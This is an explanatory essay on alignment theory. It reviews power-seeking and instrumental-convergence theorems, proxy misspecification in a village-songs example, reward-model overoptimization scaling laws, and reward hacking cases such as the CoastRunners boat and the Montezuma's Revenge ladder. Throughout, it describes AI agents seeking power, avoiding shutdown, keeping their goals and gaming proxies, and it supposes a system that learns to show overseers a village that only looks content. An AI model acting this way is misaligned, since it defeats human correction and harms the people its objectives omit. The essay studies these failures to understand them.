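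The theorem shows both that resources are useful to agents of this kind and that such agents will pursue them. But any action that produces new resources counts as pursuit, so building a single solar panel would satisfy the theorem. The wholesale stripping comes from the rules of the Bit Universe, where burning always yields a net gain and nobody resists. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that a literal maximiser would have to be more or less omniscient, and that their agent stands outside its environment, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely.

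### Counting end states

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) produced a better-known result, about agents that keep their options open. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes their setting as the standard one in reinforcement learning. In this setting, an agent moves endlessly among a finite set of states and tries to maximise its total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

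Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to end state A, or right, which lets it choose between B, C and D. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. All four states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that chooses optimally has a 75% chance of going right. With a thousand end states on the right, the chance would be about 99.9%.

The rewards don't have to be independent for this to work. If A has the highest reward, such as 9 against 1, 2 and 3 for the others, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D gives three new sets of rewards, each of which favours going right. Turner and colleagues use these swaps, called permutations, to make claims about "most" goals precise. If A is the state of being switched off and the other three are things the agent could do while running, most goals favour staying on.

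Thorstad accepts that this work is relevant to avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, but denies that it shows agents would seek power over people or pursue anything strongly enough to disempower humanity. The three-in-four figure also depends on three assumptions.

This argument assumes that the four end states are equally good candidates. If B, C and D differ only in the colour of a wall, and the agent's goal has nothing to do with colour, then all three have the same reward and the agent is as likely to go left as right. We learn little from counting end states unless they differ in ways that matter to the goals an agent might have.

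The 75% probability of going right also depends on there being no penalty for going right. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.25 lowers the probability to about 50%, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to about 27%.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally and that its reward is drawn without regard to what anyone wanted. But developers choose rewards for a purpose, and if a developer gives A the highest reward, left is the optimal choice, however many states lie on the right. Thorstad calls ignoring this purpose "designer neutrality". A trained system may also pursue something other than its training reward, so a theorem about optimal behaviour for that reward doesn't establish which behaviour training will produce.

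Defenders can answer that the theorem describes a default that developers have to overcome. Tarsney points out that this answer works only if it is hard to be confident, before deploying a new agent, that training has removed the tendency. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and nobody can derive it by counting states.

### What random desires would favour

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. No possible world is more likely than any other to satisfy Sia, and knowing how much Sia values one world reveals nothing about how much it values the others. He proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one act preserves Sia and the other destroys it.

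This is consistent with the three-in-four chance of going right in the small case. Going left is as likely to be better than "right, then B" as it is to be worse, and the same is true for C and D. Going right is more likely overall only because three of the four plans begin that way. Gallow accordingly finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later.

He finds two other biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many different worlds is an average over those worlds, so it is usually middling. An act with one certain result has a more extreme expected utility, so when there are at least three options it is more often the best (and more often the worst). The second bias is towards keeping the same desires. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that leads it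 to choose *a*. Keeping them gives Sia two possible worlds to choose from, while changing them leads to only one. If Sia's values for the three worlds are independent draws from one distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. A smarter Sia would be harder for the present Sia to predict, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Keeping more choices open can also mean risking death. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. More plans begin with Russian roulette, so other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play.

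He adds that a bias toward an act can still leave that act very unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either. By this reasoning, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either.

The natural reply is that goals don't look like this. An agent that wants only paperclips values two worlds equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, and a factory helps in a great many worlds. Gallow, answering critics online, asks which probability distribution over desires they would use instead. He also says he has no idea which bias is stronger when an early move gives Sia more options but makes the results less predictable. He is right to ask critics for a distribution, but the same question applies to his own. If the answer depends on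 the distribution, his even odds are no better a guide to real systems than the three in four.

### Does a rational agent have to keep its goals?

Gallow considers preserving one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their desires.

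It is hard to say when an agent that changes its goal makes a mistake. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it currently has. Suppose a paperclip maximiser turns itself into a staple maximiser overnight. Before the change, it had the goal of making paperclips and was making them. The next day it makes none, but it no longer has that goal, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. If dropping a goal is irrational, the mistake must lie in the choice of goals, which instrumental rationality doesn't cover.

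A defender of Bostrom can answer as Häggström answered Müller and Cannon: while the machine is still deciding, it judges the change by the number of paperclips, so a maximiser would reject it. In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one commenter expects AI systems to have preferences of roughly this form:

$$E\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $V_{t_0}$ scores that state by the agent's current values. The commenter's reasons are that people are roughly like this and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI systems that aren't.

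An agent that used $V_t$, its values at each later time, instead of $V_{t_0}$ would have reason to adopt a goal that is easy to satisfy. It could be as skilled at choosing means as an agent that used $V_{t_0}$, so the timing problem counts against the claim that skill alone makes an agent preserve its goals. The problem has much less force against a maximiser such as the archive system, whose utility function ranks whole futures by a fixed standard.

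### Power as a range of options

Tarsney tries to recover what is right in the thesis without assuming a particular environment or independent desires. He defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, almost every such agent will choose it, and will accept some small risk to get there. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a destroyed agent can in effect only do nothing, which a surviving agent could also do.

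Gallow had already warned that such results can be trivial, writing that power that requires no sacrifice is always useful, but only in the sense that birthday candles that require no sacrifice are. Tarsney grants that real options almost always involve trade-offs, so that neither option includes the other. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of random agents. In a version of his example with four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves each of the others with a chance of one sixth. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two agents.

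| Agent's utilities | Rule out the worst outcome | Boost the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the option that protects it from the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers the option with a better chance of the good outcome. No ranking of the options by how much power they give predicts both choices.

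Tarsney argues that the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most maximisers would be inclined to seek such power unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt required great sacrifices. He leaves open how often an agent would risk an attempt that might fail.

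An illustrative answer is easy to work out. Draw the utility of each outcome independently and evenly between 0 and 1. An agent can choose safely among k outcomes, or gamble. With probability s the gamble succeeds and lets it choose among n different outcomes. Otherwise it gets 0, the worst possible score. The probability that gambling has the higher expected utility is

$$s^k \cdot \frac{n}{n+k}$$

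With n at 1,000, this gives:

| Chance that the gamble succeeds | 1 safe outcome | 3 safe outcomes | 10 safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 72.7% | 34.5% |
| 60% | 59.9% | 21.5% | 0.6% |

When success is certain, nearly every random goal favours taking power, but a 40% chance of failure puts off almost all agents that have ten safe outcomes to choose from. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that utilities are spread evenly. An agent that scores nearly every outcome close to zero would give up little by risking an attempt to take power, so it would take that risk more often. Tarsney thinks the exact odds matter less than they might seem, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is "more than enough to worry about".

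### From pursuit to catastrophe

An agent could seek power without taking any from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so willing to defer to each other that any of them could have chosen the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and refuse to defer, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of another's.

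The agent must also be willing to do the harm. Thorstad objects that many models treat AI systems as wise enough to overpower humanity but foolish enough that simple reinforcement learning can describe them. He points out that existing systems can already reproduce many humanlike moral judgements, so we should not assume that a superintelligent one would fail to see why disempowering humanity is wrong.

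Defenders usually answer with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can understand a moral judgement without being moved by it. That answers the point about understanding, but not the one about motivation. Thorstad asks for an argument that AI systems would care so little about people that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and the orthogonality thesis shows only that this is possible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem implies that some concern for people may not be enough, because it has to outweigh what the agent could gain elsewhere. Sometimes it does, as when a person declines to rob a bank.

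Thorstad also asks whether the threats would last. A danger that engineers can remove with a simple technical fix is weak evidence of existential risk, even if it follows from a model.

Of these arguments, the Bit Universe and the case of near-absolute power come closest to catastrophic pursuit. Both depend on two premises that the convergence thesis doesn't establish, that the agent can expect to overcome resistance and that its goals give too little weight to the people in its way. The first would often be false if the agent had rivals of similar strength, and Tarsney thinks that in such a world we may learn relatively little from the convergence thesis about what AI agents will do.

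## Why can a small omission in a goal cost more as a system grows more capable?

A goal can give people too little weight because its author forgot to mention something. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which uses a time machine to reset events until a specified outcome occurs. The device has no mind and doesn't understand English, so a man whose mother is inside a burning building shows it a photograph of her and specifies that she should end up far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air and away from the building, which meets his specification because he didn't include that she should be alive.

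He could add that condition, but she might then survive with injuries that neither of them would accept. The essay opens with a wish for a healthy body, worded to close every such gap, even limiting the number of days a year that an illness may last. The wish takes up a whole paragraph and is still unfinished.

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) makes the same point about optimisation in general. If an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In the Bit Universe, for example, the agent burns bits that its goal doesn't count to get energy for changing the bits that the goal does count.

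Some goals are less likely than others to lead to extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that extremes are likely when a system maximises or minimises something, and less obviously so when a variable only has to reach a plausible value. A system told to store 500 works could leave the rest of the world mostly unchanged. But keeping a variable steady can also be a form of optimisation, as the post's title indicates. A system told to keep a vault's temperature as constant as possible would have reason to keep readers out, because their bodies give off heat.

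### Thirty hours a week

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem. In the model, people always prefer more of each of several attributes of the world, but a constraint such as a limited budget prevents all of them from being high at once. The people give a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world to raise the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

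Suppose a village has 30 hours a week to spend on its songs. It spends *a* hours recording them, *b* hours checking and repairing the recordings, and *c* hours changing the songs or making up new ones. Here *c* stands for people's freedom to change their traditions. True utility is ln a + ln b + ln c, so an extra hour adds more utility when spent on an activity that has few hours. The archive system's objective is the proxy ln a + ln b, which omits *c*.

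| Stage | a | b | c | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 15 hours unspent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.83 |
| Unspent hours go to a and b | 12.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 5.05 | 6.66 |
| c falls to 0.01 | 14.995 | 14.995 | 0.01 | 5.415 | 0.81 |
| c falls to 0.0001 | 14.99995 | 14.99995 | 0.0001 | 5.416 | −3.79 |

Using the idle hours raises both scores. A weak system might get no further than this, and the villagers would have good reason to be pleased, since even a perfect division of ten hours each would score only 6.91. A more capable system finds ways to free up the remaining hours. In the third row, the village has 36 seconds a week for new songs and is worse off than before the system arrived. The last step adds less than 0.001 to the proxy and lowers the villagers' score by 4.6. The omission did no harm while the system could still improve its score by using idle hours.

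Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If any *c* were left, the robot could convert a little of it into *a* and score higher. Minimising the omitted attributes isn't necessarily bad for people, so a second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level.

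One condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact (here, closed and bounded). Diminishing returns are enough for this, given some technical assumptions. If utility were instead the plain sum *a* + *b* + *c*, every hour taken from *c* would be added to *a* or *b*, and the village's utility would rise from 15 to 30 however the robot divided the hours.

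The other condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough to leave utility lower than at the start. If the law guaranteed the villagers two hours a week for new songs, the robot would finish at 14, 14 and 2 hours, for a utility of 5.97, which is still better than the start. With a guarantee of less than about 35 minutes, utility would end up lower than at the start.

The logarithm exaggerates the final losses in this example. It counts a cut from 36 seconds to a third of a second as equal to a cut from five hours to three minutes, though no villager would notice the first. If utility has a worst possible level, the losses stop there. The prediction that people end up worse off than they began seems more likely to hold in the real world than the prediction of unlimited loss.

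Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two it included, optimising the proxy eventually left true utility lower than at the start.

In the model, holding *c* at 5 would prevent the damage, which is the idea behind penalties for side effects. People could also keep revising the proxy. If the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with how often people can update its proxy, they can improve matters at each stage by counting whatever an extra hour would help most, which after the second row of the table includes *c*. Without those assumptions, revising the proxy guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of *c* for a tiny gain in *a*,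 and the only sure protection is to switch it off at once. A faster system gives people less time to notice what the proxy should count, and the method fails altogether if the system stops them from changing its objective.

### Goodhart's law in language models

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

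Developers of language models encounter Goodhart's law when they train on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's scores are a proxy for human judgement, and measuring exactly when the proxy fails would take a very large number of human judgements.

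Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

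With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued, and two curves fitted it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The coefficient α reflects the early gain and β the later damage. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its prediction at *n* = 60,000.

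Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy scores longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem. Random errors alone wouldn't explain the fall. If the proxy equalled the true score plus independent noise that was bounded or normally distributed, optimisation would partly select for lucky errors, so the true score would rise by less than the proxy suggested, but it would still rise.

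In experiments by Gao and colleagues, more optimisation made the proxy fail, but using a larger model did not make the failure noticeably worse. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they expected none of their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. They warn that the trends may break once models can.

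### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. The paper measured quality using GPT-4's judgments of pairs of answers.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, revised the picture by asking how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of feedback. Let M be the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K the KL divergence that the developers allow. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

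$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

While the divergence K is smaller than log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimisation helps, and the gain rises with the square root of K, as Gao and colleagues had seen. Beyond that point, the feedback contains too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks making things worse. The limit on optimisation should therefore grow with the data, but very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which permits about twice the divergence but yields only about 41% more gain.

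Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could deliver. The square-root-of-log form explained 95% to 99% of the variation and fit far better than a straight line or a plain square root of M, but for the smallest proxy it wasn't significantly better than log M alone. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judges and with full training of the language model to future work, so the formula is better evidence about the shape of the trade-off than about where the limit lies for any real system.

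In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much designers would have to tell a system to make its objective safe. The objective they consider scores only outcomes, and the designers fix it before the system learns about its surroundings. An untrained robot acting at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective could make the world unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a safety threshold set between these two outcomes.

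They prove that, to stay above the threshold, the objective must contain a minimum number of bits of information about what the designers want:

$$\text{bits} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\, D(V \,\|\, \epsilon)$$

V is the safety threshold, and ε is roughly how well an arbitrary objective would do. D measures the gap between them as the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. The term p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. When p is small, the designers must describe many acceptable outcomes, because they can't know in advance which will be possible.

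Marklund and colleagues expect the total amount of information needed to be prohibitive. They suggest that one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to describe, and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the total depends heavily on the formula's inputs, and nobody has measured ε or p for a real task. If V is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take nearly 8,000 times as many comparisons as Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset contains. Still, 290 megabytes is far less than the text that language models already learn from, some of which reveals what people want.

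The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or at least nothing about those outside its group. People generalise much better than that. Someone who learns that the library would object to forcing people to weave can guess that it would also object to forcing them to sing.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers supply, some proxy will outperform random behaviour if they limit optimisation by the right amount. Marklund and colleagues also point out that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system isn't explicitly optimising a score when people use it, but the theorem doesn't settle whether it might behave as though it were.

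### When a proxy stays safe

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning just the attic, worth 1 point to the owner, than for cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. In this setting, a proxy can leave things out and remain unhackable as long as they don't together outweigh anything it includes.

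The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also clean a room on some days and not others. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5 both on the proxy and in true value. Cleaning the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day averages 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 in true value. The worse plan now scores higher on the proxy because the robot has more options, even though the proxy and the owner's wishes are unchanged.

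Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can mix its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies (ways of choosing actions) exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two ranks them all equally. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, more useful unhackable proxies always exist. Restricting what a system can do may therefore make an imperfect goal safe to give it.

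Under this strict definition, a single pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order makes it hackable, even if no training process would ever move from the better policy to the worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy and counts it as hackable only if fully optimising it yields less true reward than that reference policy. A village with a guaranteed two hours for new songs would pass under the looser definition, because its final utility of 5.97 is above the 4.83 it started with. This definition is closer to what most people would want to know before switching a system on.

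The size of a proxy's largest errors also matters. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that relaxing this penalty can raise true utility without limit if the proxy's errors are light-tailed, meaning that huge errors are vanishingly rare. They also show that when the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

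For example, suppose the original model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million responses, and the proxy mistakenly scores it at a million points. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand responses gains about a thousand points on average, although it is almost exactly as useful as before and its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006. The KL penalty would have to be enormous to outweigh that gain.

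Kwa and colleagues found that existing reward models' scores are consistent with light-tailed errors, which is reassuring. But they expect that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in real-world data. Light tails also don't fully prevent the problem, since the decline that Gao and colleagues attribute to overlong answers can happen without any enormous error.

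### "It would know what we meant"

Many people find this implausible because they think a machine clever enough to reorganise a village would understand that nobody wanted it to abolish new songs.

A more capable system would probably understand what its programmers meant. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky writes that his point is about the complexity of what a machine would have to want, and he rejects the reading that he expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand or predict human values. This fits Bostrom's view that a system could know what its programmers meant but care about it only as a means to its own goal.

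The objection is stronger if developers can use that understanding to build the goal. They no longer have to list everything people care about in code, because they can ask a language model whether the library would approve of a plan and train a system on the answers. They can also train language models to do what users intend. OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT to follow instructions, and Gao and colleagues worked in the same setting. This kind of training is an attempt to build the genie in Yudkowsky's essay, to whom one can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for".

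A goal might not have to capture every value perfectly. Suppose the archive system learns that the freedom to change songs matters, but gives it only a tenth of its proper weight and so maximises ln a + ln b + 0.1 ln c. The system will leave the villagers about 1.4 hours a week for new songs, and their true utility will be 5.68, which is better than when they started. At a hundredth of the proper weight, they would get nine minutes and a utility of 3.50, which is worse than when they started. In this example, then, knowing roughly everything that matters is much safer than knowing most of it exactly. This counts in favour of systems that learn from human writing, since they are less likely to miss a value entirely than a programmer writing a formula.

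But the calculation assumes that the system measures *c* correctly however hard it optimises. In practice it would estimate people's freedom from what they say and do, and that estimate is another proxy. Training a system to follow intentions has the same weakness, because the feedback records what people approve of after seeing only part of the result. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball, though their own experiments exclude such errors by defining the gold model's labels as the truth. An archive system trained on librarians' approval could similarly learn to show them a village that looks content.

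## What goes wrong when a means is specified as an end?

The village's objective failed because it left something out. An objective can also fail because it includes something people want only as a means to something else. If the library stores works so that people can read them, a system that earns points for storage itself has the wrong goal, even though nobody forgot anything.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues study this error as a confusion of a state's reward with its value, which also counts the rewards to come. A proxy conflates the two if it blends them:

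$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

Here r is the true reward, V is the value, and β is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. (Adding a constant to the proxy or multiplying it by a positive number makes no difference, since neither changes which behaviour scores best.)

Marklund and colleagues built a small example to show that a system can earn points for the sensible steps people value and still do the job very differently from how a person would.

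### Three states

An agent moves among three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward, M. At each step it chooses to move or stay. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε, so the agent usually waits there for a long time. Moving from the means always leads to the end, and the agent always returns from the end to the common state. The person wants the highest possible average reward per step.

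If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, a round trip takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Staying at the means earns −1 per step, the lowest rate possible.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 points for being at the means. A round trip then earns 105 proxy points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. A maximiser therefore goes to the means and never leaves. A lemma in the paper's extended version implies that any value above about 0.99 is enough to cause this.

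A proxy of 5 corresponds to a β of only about 6%. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the means has a value of about 97 and the end about 99, because being one step away from the end is nearly as good as being there. Even a small share of that 97 outweighs the true reward of −1.

| β | Proxy reward at the means | Proxy average for round trips | Proxy average for staying | True average of what the agent does |
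|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 1% | −0.02 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1 |
| 6% | 4.88 | 1.03 | 4.88 | −1 |
| 100% | 97.06 | 1.92 | 97.06 | −1 |

The true average doesn't decline gradually. Conflation of 2% does no harm at all, and at 3% the agent's behaviour becomes the worst possible.

Theorem 1 generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, an agent that maximises the proxy will earn a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. How large M and how small ε must be depends on the degree of conflation, so the theorem does not imply that slight conflation ruins every task of this shape. In the table, for example, conflation of 1% is safe. When M is very large, the tipping point is close to ε, so if the agent can successfully set out for the end only one time in a thousand,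 conflation is safe only up to about 0.1%.

The result also depends on how much weight the agent gives to later steps. The agent in the example maximizes its long-run average. If it instead counted each step for 10% less than the one before, the proxy of 5 would do no harm. Starting from the means, moving on would be worth about 102 points by the proxy and staying only 50, because the 100 points at the end are one step away.

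Marklund and colleagues suggest that conflation is dangerous when the agent can't often visit the states with high rewards but can often visit states that have a high value and a reward well below average. They expect the problem in many richer environments like this, but Theorem 1 covers only their three-state example, and they leave a general theorem to future work. They also say that their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

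### How human choices mislead a learner

Reward models can also learn from people's comparisons of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The learning algorithm assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends, just as Alice chose vegetables for her health.

Suppose a woman compares two one-step clips that both start at the means. In one clip the agent stays there, and in the other it moves to the end. Moving earns 101 points more reward, so if she judged by reward alone, she would choose it almost every time. But she knows that an agent that stays can still move to the end at the next step. Staying is therefore worth only 1.97 points less than moving, 1 point for the penalty and 0.97 for the delay. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, she picks the clip that moves only about 88% of the time, and the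 algorithm infers that the end is worth about 2 points more than the means. When she compares clips that start in the common state, she nearly always prefers the one that reaches the means, because its value is 97 points higher. The algorithm infers that the means has a reward 97 points higher than the common state, although its true reward is 1 point lower.

With unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant (Theorem 2), which is the 100% conflation in the last row of the table. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this reward always ends up with an average of −1 (Theorem 3). The end doesn't have to be especially valuable for this to happen, since with ε at 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough.

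The theorems assume that people judge one-step clips and take the future fully into account. Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the algorithm would learn a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but Theorems 2 and 3 don't establish it.

Developers can also ask people not to look ahead. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used clips of about 1.7 seconds and told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. That instruction should help, though it is hard to say which of these short clips is better without thinking about what would happen next in each.

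Varying the situation may be a more promising remedy. Alice's choice at one meal fits two explanations, but if she stops eating vegetables after learning that they do nothing for her health, the only explanation left is that she ate them for her health. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) cites earlier studies that found less ambiguity about people's rewards when they combined behaviour from several tasks. To separate a means from an end, those tasks must include some in which the means no longer leads to the end.

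### A ladder, a boat and a bicycle

The clearest reported case comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key and needs the key to complete the level, after which the game ends. Marklund and colleagues describe agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained with a learned reward, which was high when an agent moved up the ladder. The agents stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Both dangerous properties are present, since an agent can complete the level only once but can stand on the ladder for any length of time.

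In Private Eye, another game from the same experiments, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, which earned points from the learned reward but none from the game. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward gave points for almost catching him. They regard this as a separate fault.

It is less clear that the agent went to the ladder because of human foresight. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a program rather than a person compared the clips, using the game's true reward. If the agents on the ladder learned from that program's labels, the labels involved no human foresight. The reward model could still have assigned reward to the ladder because high-scoring clips happened to include it. In some runs, the software also automatically marked clips of expert play, which includes climbing ladders,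 as better than clips of the agent's early play. The ladder example is therefore good evidence that a learned reward function can reward a means as if it were an end, but weaker evidence for the cause described in Theorem 2.

In other cases, people wrote the reward by hand. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it gets any reward, so designers often add rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can greatly speed up learning.

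OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats this as reward shaping gone wrong. The points for targets were part of the game's own scoring system, though, and the OpenAI researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Because the score didn't directly reward progress around the course, the example shows what happens when a proxy consists almost entirely of means, but not that a slight error in the proxy would have been enough to cause the same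 behavior.

The third agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) at first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal. Marklund and colleagues say that it circled the goal, but according to the passage from the original paper that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, it circled the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

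None of these agents did any damage outside a simulation, and a designer who saw the boat circling in a lagoon would fix the score. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical fault that would be harder to notice. An AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute and then for gradually longer. Its reward is based on comparisons of professional transcripts, so it probably gets points for each short success. It gets no more points once a patient recovers and leaves. The therapist could therefore keep asking for only one minute, which would keep the sessions pleasant but mean the patient never recovers. A provider might notice and correct this, but the system could then settle on another intermediate step.

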